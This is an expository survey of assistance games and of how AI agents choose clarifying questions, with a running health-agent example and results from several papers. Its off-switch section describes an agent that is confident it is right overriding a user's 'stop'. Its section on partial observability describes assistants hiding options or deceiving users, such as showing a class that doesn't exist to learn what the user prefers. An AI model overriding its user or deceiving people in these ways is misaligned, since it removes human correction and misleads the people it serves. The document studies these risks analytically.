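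In a simulated test with 500 randomly chosen goals, a robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach it than from those of an expert who only tried to collect the most reward. On a map with two good places, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, while the teacher visited both. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed its teacher was fairly consistent but not perfect, because a robot that assumes perfection cannot tell apart the many goals that lead to the same path.

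### Learning the goal first, or learning it while helping

A more obvious design has two separate parts, one that finds out what the person wants and another that then pursues it. Shah and colleagues call this design reward learning and compare it with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah explained the difference to Robin Chauhan on the TalkRL podcast, using an example about a pie.

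A robot has to bake a pie for Alice. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but she is at the office and the robot cannot reach her. Any guess has a good chance of being wrong. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot can make that first, ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home, and then finish the pie.

A system that must settle the goal before it acts cannot follow that plan, because the plan has the robot start work before it asks and use the answer to finish. Such a system must either guess now or wait for Alice to return. The assistive robot saves time by starting with work that leaves all her options open. If it had started with the filling, it would have had to guess which one Alice wanted.

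For the health agent, the equivalent of the crust is free time in the user's week, which all three plans need. The agent can look for three free hours in her calendar before it knows how she will use them, but it should not yet pay for a non-refundable running course.

Shah's second point is that an assistive agent asks only about things that could affect what it does. A household robot whose only task is to learn its owner's reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if Martians landed, since all the answers reveal her preferences. But a robot that plans its actions and questions together can predict that Martians are unlikely to land, and can put off that question until they do. Similarly, the health agent doesn't need to ask how the user feels about knee surgery while it is choosing an exercise class.

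An assistive agent can also learn and help during the same task. In Shah's example, a robot is putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher when it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches a mixing bowl. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* (2018) describes a similar game, in which a human and a robot each add one ingredient at a time and only the human knows the recipe. The robot can respond to what the human adds before it is sure of the recipe.

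Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before the robot acts. A developer can make reward learning more like assistance by alternating between the two phases. For example, a chat assistant might ask a question, draft a plan and ask again. But the developer then has to decide when to switch, whereas an assistive agent decides this itself based on what is at stake. Shah also said that the comparison concerns agents that solve the mathematical problem optimally, and that it leaves open how to build one.

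### A test with a very large number of goals

For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. Only she can see the blueprint, so the assistant has to work out how to help from what she builds. They share a score, which gains a point for each block either of them places or breaks correctly and loses one for each mistake.

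A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, the assistant mostly learned that placing a block is usually a mistake, so it did almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the system that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by simulating possible sequences of moves, but in an assistance game the assistant doesn't know which moves will earn points or what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network that outputs a suggested action, an estimate of how well things will go from here, and predictions of which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next.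 The assistant uses these outputs to simulate the future and choose what to do.

The method also needs a model of how the user acts. Models that assumed people build almost optimally were much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated recordings of people predicted actions well but built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning worked best, using recordings of just five people in 18 sessions.

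Laidlaw and colleagues compared the resulting assistant with one they had trained to imitate people, including an expert human assistant. Training by imitation resembles an early stage in training chatbots. The first three columns of results come from tests with the simulated person, and the last comes from tests with 16 real participants.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating out of 5 |
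|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

The real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and someone broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

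This is good evidence that an agent can help while it is still unsure of the goal, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence about asking, because the assistant could move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, but could not ask a question in words. The participants also had an exact blueprint, which nobody has for a goal like "better health".

Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for language models in which the assistant could ask questions. Each chat message would count as an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask because a question in the second message could improve the result in the tenth. They contrast this with the usual training on human ratings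 of single replies, which discourages clarifying questions.

### What a pair of learners can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in tests, but there is no proof of how well it will do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with such a proof for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the person learns what she wants this time and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not what she wants, and responds. Both receive the same reward. They start with no agreed meaning for any action, so they have to develop a shared code for communicating as they go.

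Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by "assistance regret":

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight) − (total reward the two actually received)

They prove a guarantee for α = 1 − 1/e, which means that over enough rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every such game, unless two classes of computational problems that most experts think are different are the same.

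The figure of 63% comes from a pattern of diminishing returns. Suppose the health user can communicate only by pressing buttons, and the agent assigns one plan to each button. With one button, its best choice is endurance training, with an expected utility of 5.46. A second button, for the sleep programme, adds 1.64 and brings the total to 7.10, because each user can press whichever button suits her better. A third, for the gentle programme, adds only 0.72, bringing the total to 7.82. When returns diminish like this, efficient methods can achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best result, even when there are far too many possible assignments to check one by one.

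The two players also have to learn at the same time without confusing each other. The proof shows that they can do this if the person rarely changes her strategy and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. Their total regret over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^(3/4). At that rate, making the average shortfall per round ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two agree in advance on a code for announcing her changes of strategy, the same improvement takes only about 100 times as many rounds. Ordinary language can convey far more than such a code, which suggests that an assistant gains a lot from being able to talk to its user.

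The guarantee holds even if the person wants something different in every round, as long as what she wants does not depend on what the agent did earlier. It therefore does not cover a user whose tastes change because of the programme the agent chose for her. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a learning algorithm of her own, which no real user will do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with a single fixed goal, such as an eight-week health plan, for future work.

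### When a confident agent stops deferring

One attraction of assistance games is that an uncertain agent has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors, studies a simple case. Suppose the health agent is thinking of cancelling the user's gym membership to pay for a sleep course. It gives a 60% chance that this would be worth 4 points to her and a 40% chance that it would cost her 5. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.4, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the agent proposes the change and she approves it only when it is good for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. In general, if u is the value of the action to her and she judges it correctly:

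E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the value of deciding without her. The two sides are equal when the agent is certain whether u is positive, so it gains nothing by asking, and any drawback of asking is a reason not to.

The agent has less reason to ask if it thinks she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it is now 95% sure that the change would be good for her, and assumes that she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The expected value is 3.40 if it asks and does as she says, and 3.55 if it goes ahead without asking. Even if it asks and she says "stop", the probability that the change is good falls only to 68%, and going ahead still has an expected value of 1.1, so the agent will override her.

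AI safety researchers call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can about what a person wants, it learns nothing new from her objections. If its conclusions are correct, overriding her serves her interests as she sees them, and some defenders of assistance games accept this. An agent that is confident and wrong is more dangerous. For example, the agent that misunderstood the running club would treat its user's objection to a solitary treadmill as a mistake.

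The result also depends on the game having only one round. An agent that expects to make more proposals has a reason to stay switched on after the user rejects the first, because the next might be better. Designers can fix this by letting the user reply either "not that" or "switch off". If she chooses "switch off" when she could have said "not that", she is telling the agent that nothing it could propose is worth having. But the result still depends heavily on details like this, which a designer could easily get wrong.

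Using a broader set of hypotheses and checking for a poor fit reduce the risk of false confidence but do not remove it. A designer can also require the agent to stop when told to, whatever it believes. That seems sensible for an agent with access to someone's money, but assistance games were supposed to make such rules unnecessary.

An assistant that deferred completely, asking permission before every small step, would be safe but almost useless. It should ask when it has real doubts, which requires its confidence to match how often it is right.

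### When an agent gains by hiding something

The original game assumes that both players can see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues drop this assumption and ask whether an assistant that shares the person's goal would ever keep information from her.

An agent often also has a reason to give the person information. In one example, an assistant installs software that a person needs for an experiment, and the installation fails half the time. Running the experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. If she cannot tell whether it works, she does best not to run the experiment, which is worth 0. If the assistant turns on error messages, she runs it only when the software works, for an expected reward of 0.5. An assistant that aimed only for her approval might hide a failure.

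But Emmons and colleagues also find three situations in which the best assistant hides something.

Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with her system. If the assistant has no other way to tell her, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list.

An assistant that is trying to learn what a person prefers can have a reason to mislead her. Suppose she is choosing a computer for a job and has a strong preference about the type of processor but a weak one about the brand. If the available machines differ only in brand, her choice reveals nothing about the stronger preference. The assistant could learn more by making one machine appear to have a different type of processor. Similarly, the health agent could show the user a swimming class that doesn't exist to see whether she would pick it over running.

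**The third reason is human error.** Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary shows her only which is better, so she treats the better one as worth its average, 4. The full manual also shows her its exact value. If her choices are noisily rational with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. The assistant should therefore give her the summary.

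Being able to talk solves the first two problems. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant and the person can send each other messages freely, there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant hides nothing and the person can take what she sees at face value. The health agent can ask whether she likes swimming. An agent that can't ask may have a reason to trick people into revealing what they want, so the argument for questions goes beyond efficiency.

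Talking does not solve the third problem, but the gain in that example is small and depends on the exact form of the user model. In all these cases the hiding benefits the person, since the assistant shares her goal and acts optimally. Emmons and colleagues point out that a real assistant may do neither. If it has the wrong idea of what she wants, it may take the option she would have chosen off the list.

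### What the theory says about a trained network

Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that assistance games are first of all a tool for analysis, and even their supporters do not present them as a recipe for building AI systems. An agent that follows the theory has to track its uncertainty about the goal, and Hadfield-Menell thought the methods of the time could not do this well enough for very advanced systems.

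Lawrence Chan is more pessimistic. Chan began working on assistance games as an intern in 2017 and wrote a paper about people who are still learning their own preferences. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026), Chan says the approach never caught on widely because it was too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. By 2022, developers had settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Chan considers much cruder because no human acts alongside the AI. Chan also thinks the theory itself was not very fruitful.

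The newer results weaken the first of these criticisms more than the second. AssistanceZero shows that the approach can handle an enormous number of goals, though in a block-building game rather than in conversation. Interest in the approach remains concentrated. Stuart Russell co-wrote the 2016 paper, AssistanceZero, the 2026 guarantees and the work on hidden observations.

A deeper problem is that deep learning may not produce the kind of agent the theory describes, one that has a belief about the person's goal and chooses the best action given that belief. Training a neural network only selects for behaviour that scores well in the training situations, and many different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. One network might ask the health user about her knee because it is unsure how much she cares about it. Another might ask because questions about knees earned high scores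 in training. The two would look the same until a user mentioned something unfamiliar, such as a fear of crowded gyms, which the first network would have a reason to ask about and the second might not.

AssistanceZero partly meets this objection because it outputs an explicit prediction of the goal, which developers can inspect. But when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off planning and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well. It was no longer using the prediction to plan, so developers could not be sure that the prediction explained its actions. A more direct test for a conversational agent would be to change what it knows. If it asks about the user's knee only when it needs to, it should stop asking once she has told it the answer, or when every remaining plan is equally good for her knee.

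## Choosing which question to ask

Most users will answer only a few questions before they lose patience, so an agent has to choose which ones to ask. If a user wants better health, the agent could ask "Which matters most to you?", "Is pain your main concern?" or "What time of day suits you?", but some answers would help it choose a plan much more than others. The agent can score questions in advance, either by how much it expects the answer to improve the plan it chooses or by how much uncertainty it expects the answer to remove.

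### Two ways to score a question

The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do for the person once it has the answer to a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this measure to language-model agents and trace it to a 1961 book by the decision theorists Raiffa and Schlaifer. For a question q with possible answers y:

VoI(q) = E[V(y)] − V

V is the expected utility of the best plan under the agent's current belief. V(y) is the same quantity after the agent hears answer y, and E is the average over possible answers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

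Suppose the health agent asks, "Is heart disease your main concern?" Half of users say yes, and the agent chooses endurance training, which is worth 7.7 to them. The other half say no, which leaves a 60% chance that the user is mood-first and a 40% chance of mobility-first. The agent then chooses the sleep programme, which has the highest expected utility, 6.50. Asking gives an average utility of 7.10, compared with 5.46 if the agent chooses without asking, so the value of the question is 1.64.

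Expected information gain is how much uncertainty the agent expects an answer to remove, whether or not the answer changes what it does. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for choosing experiments:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

H is entropy, and θ is what the agent wants to learn about the person. The agent starts with 1.49 bits of uncertainty about the user's type. A "yes" to the heart question leaves no uncertainty and a "no" leaves 0.97 bits, so on average the answer removes 1 bit.

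The table gives both scores for five questions, assuming that the user answers correctly and that the eight time slots are equally likely to suit her.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected utility after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which matters most: heart, mood and sleep, or mobility and pain? | 1.49 | 7.82 | 2.36 |
| Is heart disease your main concern? | 1.00 | 7.10 | 1.64 |
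| Is mood or sleep your main concern? | 0.88 | 6.78 | 1.32 |
| Is pain your main concern? | 0.72 | 6.50 | 1.04 |
| Which of these eight time slots suits you? | 3.00 | 5.46 | 0 |

Both measures rank the first four questions in the same order, but they differ completely on the last. The time slot question yields twice as many bits as any other, because the agent learns which of eight possibilities is true. But if all three plans can run in any slot, the agent will choose endurance training whatever she says. The question would become valuable if, say, the running group met only at six in the morning.

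A question has value of information only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does. People can apply this test without mathematics. For *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to clarifying questions, two researchers rated candidate questions on whether the answers could affect the assistant's recommendation. They kept the highest-rated question for each of 18 decisions.

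Information gain also doesn't measure the stakes. If the plans' utilities were all ten times closer together, every value in the last column would be ten times smaller, but the number of bits would stay the same. Neither formula includes the time and effort a question takes, which the agent must also consider when deciding whether to ask at all.

### When the agent does not know what it will have to decide

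Value of information seems the better measure for an agent that knows its options. Calculating it requires a list of those options and an estimate of how good each would be for each kind of user. An assistant that will help someone for years cannot list every decision it will face, but it can still calculate information gain, which requires only a belief about what the person wants and a prediction of how they would answer.

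The drawback is that the agent may ask about details that will never matter. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many different weights lead to the same behaviour. A user with weights of (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) should get endurance training, as should the heart-first user with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A question that distinguishes between these two users would reduce the agent's uncertainty without improving its choice.

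Ellis and colleagues propose a compromise. The developer decides what makes two reward functions alike, for example that they rank the same options in the same order. The system then simulates each possible answer to a question, draws pairs of reward functions from its updated belief, and measures how well they agree. It asks the question that leads to the most agreement on average. Further questions stop being useful once all the remaining reward functions rank the options in the same way.

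The options in this comparison can differ from the ones in the questions. In one experiment, the system asked about comments on a forum for veterinary advice and then had to judge writing quality on a philosophy forum. Similarly, a health agent could ask about exercise classes the user knows while trying to learn how she would rank next year's treatments. Across three sets of experiments, the method learned reward functions that carried over to new settings up to 85% better than those learned with information gain. Simulated people gave all the answers, following the same noisily rational model that the system assumed.

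### Looking more than one question ahead

Most systems score each question as if it were the last, because there are too many possible sequences of questions to check them all. This often works well. For example, if the health agent can ask only yes/no questions, the heart question has the highest value, and starting with it also identifies the user's type in the fewest questions, an average of 1.5 compared with 1.8 when starting with the pain question.

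But scoring one question at a time can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose the agent is considering a swimming course that would be worth 2 points more than the current plan if the user can swim and lives near a pool, and 3 points less otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true. If the agent asks only whether she can swim and she says yes, the course is still worth 0.5 points less than the current plan on average, so the agent would not book it. The same is true if it asks only about the pool. An agent that looks one question ahead would therefore ask neither, even though asking both is worth 0.5 points on average, because there is a 25% chance that both answers are yes and the course adds 2 points.

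### Prenatal testing: 108 outcomes and a handful of questions

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Chajewska, Koller and Parr used value of information to choose which questions to ask pregnant women considering prenatal testing. At the time, doctors could use two tests to detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, and both increased the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling carried a higher risk than amniocentesis, but it was more accurate and doctors could do it earlier. A woman had to decide whether to have one of the tests and then, in light of any result, whether to end the pregnancy.

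Each outcome in their model has five parts: which test the woman had, whether the fetus had the condition, whether she lost or ended the pregnancy, whether she knew the fetus's status, and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. These combine to give 108 outcomes. Some are impossible or very unlikely, but more than 70 remain.

The traditional way to measure a person's utility for an outcome is the standard gamble. An interviewer asks the person to choose between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two equally attractive, and that value of p is her utility for the outcome. This takes several questions per outcome, so a full interview would last hours.

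Clinicians had often avoided the problem by using a single utility function for every patient, which led to a recommendation that all women over 35 have a test. The chance of an abnormality does rise with age, but Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice also depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Two women of the same age who faced the same risks could therefore have good reasons to choose differently.

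Their program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it estimates from women who have already completed full interviews. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current belief.
2. Estimate how much utility the woman would lose, on average, by following this strategy instead of the one that is best for her. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
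3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the belief with her answer and return to the first step.

In the health example, the expected loss before any questions is 7.82 − 5.46 = 2.36. If the user says that heart disease is her main concern, the loss falls to zero. If she says it is not, the agent would choose the sleep programme, with an expected loss of 1.44. Under the stopping rule, an agent with a threshold of 1.5 would stop after either answer, while one with a threshold of 1 would ask a second question after a "no".

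Each question in the prenatal program is a single standard gamble. The answer shows only whether the woman's utility for an outcome is above or below the probability in the gamble, which Chajewska and colleagues call the split point. A split point could be any number from 0 to 1, but they prove that the best one is always a value at which two strategies are equally good, so the program can check a short list of split points for each outcome. It often asks about a different outcome next, without first trying to find the exact utility of the current one.

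Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on utility functions that earlier researchers had elicited from 51 pregnant women. They estimated the starting distribution from four-fifths of the women, tested the program on the rest, and repeated this until every woman had been in the test group. The table gives ranges across maternal ages, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Loss threshold | Average number of questions | Average loss | Worst loss |
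|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

A few well-chosen questions were therefore enough for most women, even with 108 outcomes in the model. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than to stop too soon. But the worst loss under the looser threshold was 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. Even when the average loss is low, one person can get a bad recommendation, which matters in a decision this serious.

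The study has other limitations. The program took its answers from the women's recorded utilities, not from interviews with new patients, so the simulated answers were always consistent. Chajewska and colleagues also assumed that a woman's utilities do not depend on her age. For the reported results, they treated utilities for different outcomes as independent, because 51 women were too few to show reliably how those utilities are related.

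### Learning which preferences go together

When preferences are correlated, one answer can tell the agent about several dimensions. Suppose half of a health agent's users are sociable, and 80% of sociable users want group classes, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that 70% of sociable users prefer evenings, compared with 30% of the others. If a new user says she wants group classes, the probability that she is sociable rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability that she prefers evenings rises from 50% to 62%.

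*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system built on this principle that personalises an assistant's responses, for example how formal or detailed they are. CAPE first learns which preferences go together from other people's complete preference profiles. With a new user, it updates a hidden summary of her preferences after each answer and usually picks the question that should reveal most about that summary. After five questions it predicts all her preferences, including those it did not ask about, and a separate language model writes a response to suit them.

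In one example, CAPE asks two users whether they want a conversational tone. It next asks the user who says yes about humour and the user who says no about formal definitions, because people who dislike a casual tone often want formal definitions. It finds all three of each user's preferences within five questions. A model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

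Bose and colleagues tested the methods on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. A score of 0 means the answers suit users no better than generic ones, and 100 means they suit users as well as answers written with full knowledge of their preferences.

| Method | Score across the four subjects |
|---|---|
| Prompting a language model to ask good questions | 18–31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55–76 |
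| Average preferences, with no questions | 72–82 |
| CAPE, with five questions | 77–87 |

CAPE did best in every subject, with about 12,000 parameters compared with 8 billion for the reinforcement-learning model. But a baseline that assumed average preferences and asked nothing came within four to six points of it. The correlations contributed more to CAPE's gain over this baseline than the choice of questions did. Without them, even asking many questions barely improved on the baseline. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved only about one question per user.

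This suggests that an agent with good records of past users should first use them to guess what a new user wants, then ask about ways that user may differ. But the users were simulated and chose from fixed lists of preferences. Real people can be inconsistent, and some want things that few past users wanted. A health agent that had learned from young gym members might draw the wrong conclusions about a 70-year-old who asks for group classes.

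### Using a language model to score questions

Most requests to an AI agent do not come with a decision model and a database, as prenatal testing does. A language model can partly make up for this by proposing what the person might want, suggesting questions and predicting how she would answer each one.

In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have a model write several candidate questions and a varied set of solutions that fit the request so far. The model then answers every question for every solution. If all the solutions are equally likely and each implies a definite answer, the best yes/no question is the one that splits them in half. For example, if the request is to search a list for an item, some solutions might return the item's position while others only report whether it is there, and a good question would separate the two groups.

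The tests used programming problems and a version of 20 Questions in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes/no questions. Scoring the questions explicitly worked better than asking the model which was best. Treating all candidate animals as equally likely also worked better than using the model's probabilities, which were biased towards certain animals.

The benefit was smaller for more capable models. All the models in these tests are now old, so current ones may need less help.

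Splitting the possibilities evenly works only if each one implies a clear answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the example of a system that wants to learn someone's taste in films and asks for her favourite ice cream. The system cannot predict the answer, so the question looks informative, but the answer would reveal nothing about films. An equivalent formula for information gain makes the problem clear:

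EIG(q) = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

The first term is how uncertain the agent is about the answer. The second is how uncertain it would still be if it knew θ (here, her taste in films). For the ice cream question, the two terms are equal, so the information gain is zero.

Choudhury and colleagues' system calculates both terms. It also discards any hypothesis that conflicts with an earlier answer, because language models often propose things the user has already ruled out. With this system, GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals in 20 Questions. GPT-4o identified 45 when it simply asked questions, and 70 when it chose among the candidate questions by its own judgement instead of by their scores. Without the check against earlier answers, the full system identified only 25, so keeping track of past answers mattered at least as much as choosing good questions.

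The system also recommended films to 200 simulated users after asking them five multiple-choice questions. Its recommendations got higher ratings than those of the simpler methods, but the improvement was smaller than in the guessing game. Preferences are harder to identify than animals because they are vaguer and overlap more.

*CLAIM* (2026) uses several language models instead of one. The models answer the request before and after a simulated reply to each clarifying question, and the system chooses the question that most reduces the differences between their answers. As with sampled readings of a request, some of these differences may come from gaps in the models' knowledge that the user cannot fill.

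### Questions that are easy to answer

A question can be informative in theory but nearly impossible for a person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that is learning how fast to move and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be right. An older method, which chooses questions to rule out as many possibilities as it can, would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can tell these speeds apart. The older method even gives its highest score to a question whose two options are identical.

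Bıyık and colleagues show that information gain avoids this problem if the robot has a realistic model of how people choose. When a person finds two options about equally good, her answer is nearly random, so the second term in the formula above is large and the question gets a low score. The best questions are ones that the person would be sure how to answer but whose answers the robot cannot predict.

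Value of information favours easy questions for the same reason, as the health example shows. Suppose the agent asks the user to choose between two of the three plans. The table compares a user who always picks the plan that is better for her with a noisily rational user with β = 1.

| Plans in the question | Value if she never slips | Value if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance training or the sleep programme | 1.64 | 1.53 |
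| Endurance training or the gentle programme | 1.64 | 1.20 |
| The sleep programme or the gentle programme | 1.32 | 0.67 |

If users always answered correctly, the first two questions would be equally good, because both separate heart-first users from everyone else. But a mood-first user values endurance training at 3.5 and the gentle programme at 4.5, a difference so small that she would wrongly pick endurance training 27% of the time. The last question loses about half its value because heart-first users, who make up half of all users, care little for either plan and find it hard to choose.

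In a user study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Half of each person's questions came from the older method and half from information gain, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. They also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions, though the study tested this only in the simulated tasks.

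Adding an "about equal" option also helped in simulations, because the simulated users then gave fewer wrong answers. A health agent should probably offer one too, because a user who is indifferent between two plans can tell the agent more by saying so than by making a forced choice.

The prenatal program's questions were also fairly easy to answer, although its designers had not included ease in the calculation. People answer standard gambles most reliably when the probability in the question is far from the point at which they would be indifferent. On average, the program's first question was 0.41 from that point on the 0-to-1 scale, its second 0.21 and its third 0.13. The average over 20 questions was 0.21.

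### Open questions, fixed choices and concrete examples

The agent also has to decide what form a question should take. A yes/no question can provide at most 1 bit of information, while one with eight possible answers can provide up to 3. Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend questions with a few answers that divide the possibilities evenly. They note that the most informative question would list every possible solution and ask the person to choose one, but the person would then have to study them all.

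Questions with fixed choices are also easier to score, because the agent can list every answer and work out what it would do after each one. Dong et al. and Choudhury et al. both limit their systems to such questions for this reason. But the person might find it easier to explain herself in a sentence.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared several forms of question in an early study with 388 people. In some groups, GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. The paper calls this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). Some of these people got open questions, some got yes/no questions, and others judged examples the model made up, such as an article about fusion cooking. All of them could answer in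 as much detail as they liked. In the comparison groups, people instead wrote a short description of their preferences or labelled ready-made examples. The model then predicted people's judgements of new cases.

Answers to GPT-4's questions often gave it more information about what people wanted than their written instructions or their labels on ready-made examples did. People reported that answering took less effort than writing instructions or labelling, and that the questions brought up considerations they had not thought of. Open questions can draw out the broadest information, but they may be too vague or too hard to answer. Yes/no questions are easy to answer, and made-up examples can show people cases they had not imagined. The model chose its questions without calculating information gain, so the study is better evidence for asking questions than for choosing them carefully.

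Handa, Gal and colleagues added that calculation in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024). In their system, OPEN, a language model lists ten features that might affect which news articles a user likes. OPEN then finds the pair of options, each with two of these features, that offers the most information about how much weight the user gives each feature. The language model turns the pair into an ordinary question and writes a sample article for each option, so the user can react to something concrete. A health agent could do the same by describing two sample weeks instead of asking the user to compare "mobility" with "mood".

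About 40 people tried each version. The calculated pairs worked better than pairs the language model chose, and predictions based on explicit weights were more accurate than the language model's predictions from the same answers. But when the language model made the predictions, open questions did far better than either kind of pair. A person who explains what she likes to read can describe many features at once, while a choice between two options shows only which one she prefers.

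Open questions can also reveal a wish the agent has not considered, such as the running-club user's wish for company. Neither score includes the value of such a discovery, because the agent calculates both from the hypotheses it already has. A question such as "What would make you keep going to a class?" may therefore get a low score even though it is the most likely to reveal what the agent has missed. One practical approach is to begin with an open question whatever its score, add any new dimension from the answer to the agent's list, and then use the scores to choose among more specific questions.

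## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Even the best available question may not be worth asking. It takes the user's time, may interrupt something she cares about more, and delays the work. If the agent puts these drawbacks on the same scale as the benefit of a better plan, they become a single number, the cost of asking, c. The agent should ask the best question it has if

VoI(q) − c > 0

and otherwise act. After each answer it updates its belief and applies the rule again.

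Suppose the health agent can ask only yes/no questions, and each one lowers the user's utility by 1 point. "Is heart disease your main concern?" has a value of 1.64, so the agent asks it. If she says yes, the agent knows her type and recommends endurance training. If she says no, a second question that separates mood-first from mobility-first users has a value of 1.44, so the agent asks again. On average, the agent asks 1.5 questions and leaves the user 0.86 points better off, after subtracting the utility lost to the questions, than if it had acted at once.

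At a cost of 1.5, only the first question is still worth asking. At a cost of 2, the agent asks nothing.

Whether to ask also depends on the agent's starting belief. Suppose it gives the three types probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Endurance training then has an expected utility of about 7.25, and even the full question, "Which matters most?", would raise that by only 0.48. If asking lowers utility by 1, the agent should act without asking.

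Being 90% sure is not always enough to act without asking, though. If the choice were between operations instead of exercise plans, and the utilities were ten times further apart, the same question would be worth 4.8, and the agent should ask it.

### Simpler stopping rules

Instead of calculating the value of information, a developer can have the agent ask a fixed number of questions or keep asking until its confidence passes a threshold, but neither rule accounts for how much a mistake would matter.

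Dong and colleagues compared these rules with one based on value of information. In their system, a language model estimates how likely each possible intent is and simulates the answers to several candidate questions. The system asks the best question as long as its value exceeds the penalty for asking. One test combined two guessing games. Identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a real doctor-patient conversation was worth 10. With the same penalty per question in both games, the system kept asking about diseases for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold had stopped.

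The table gives the scores for both games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. Dong and colleagues tried nine settings for the simpler rules, and the table shows the best-scoring one at each penalty.

| Cost per question | Best simpler rule | Its score | Score using value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
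| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

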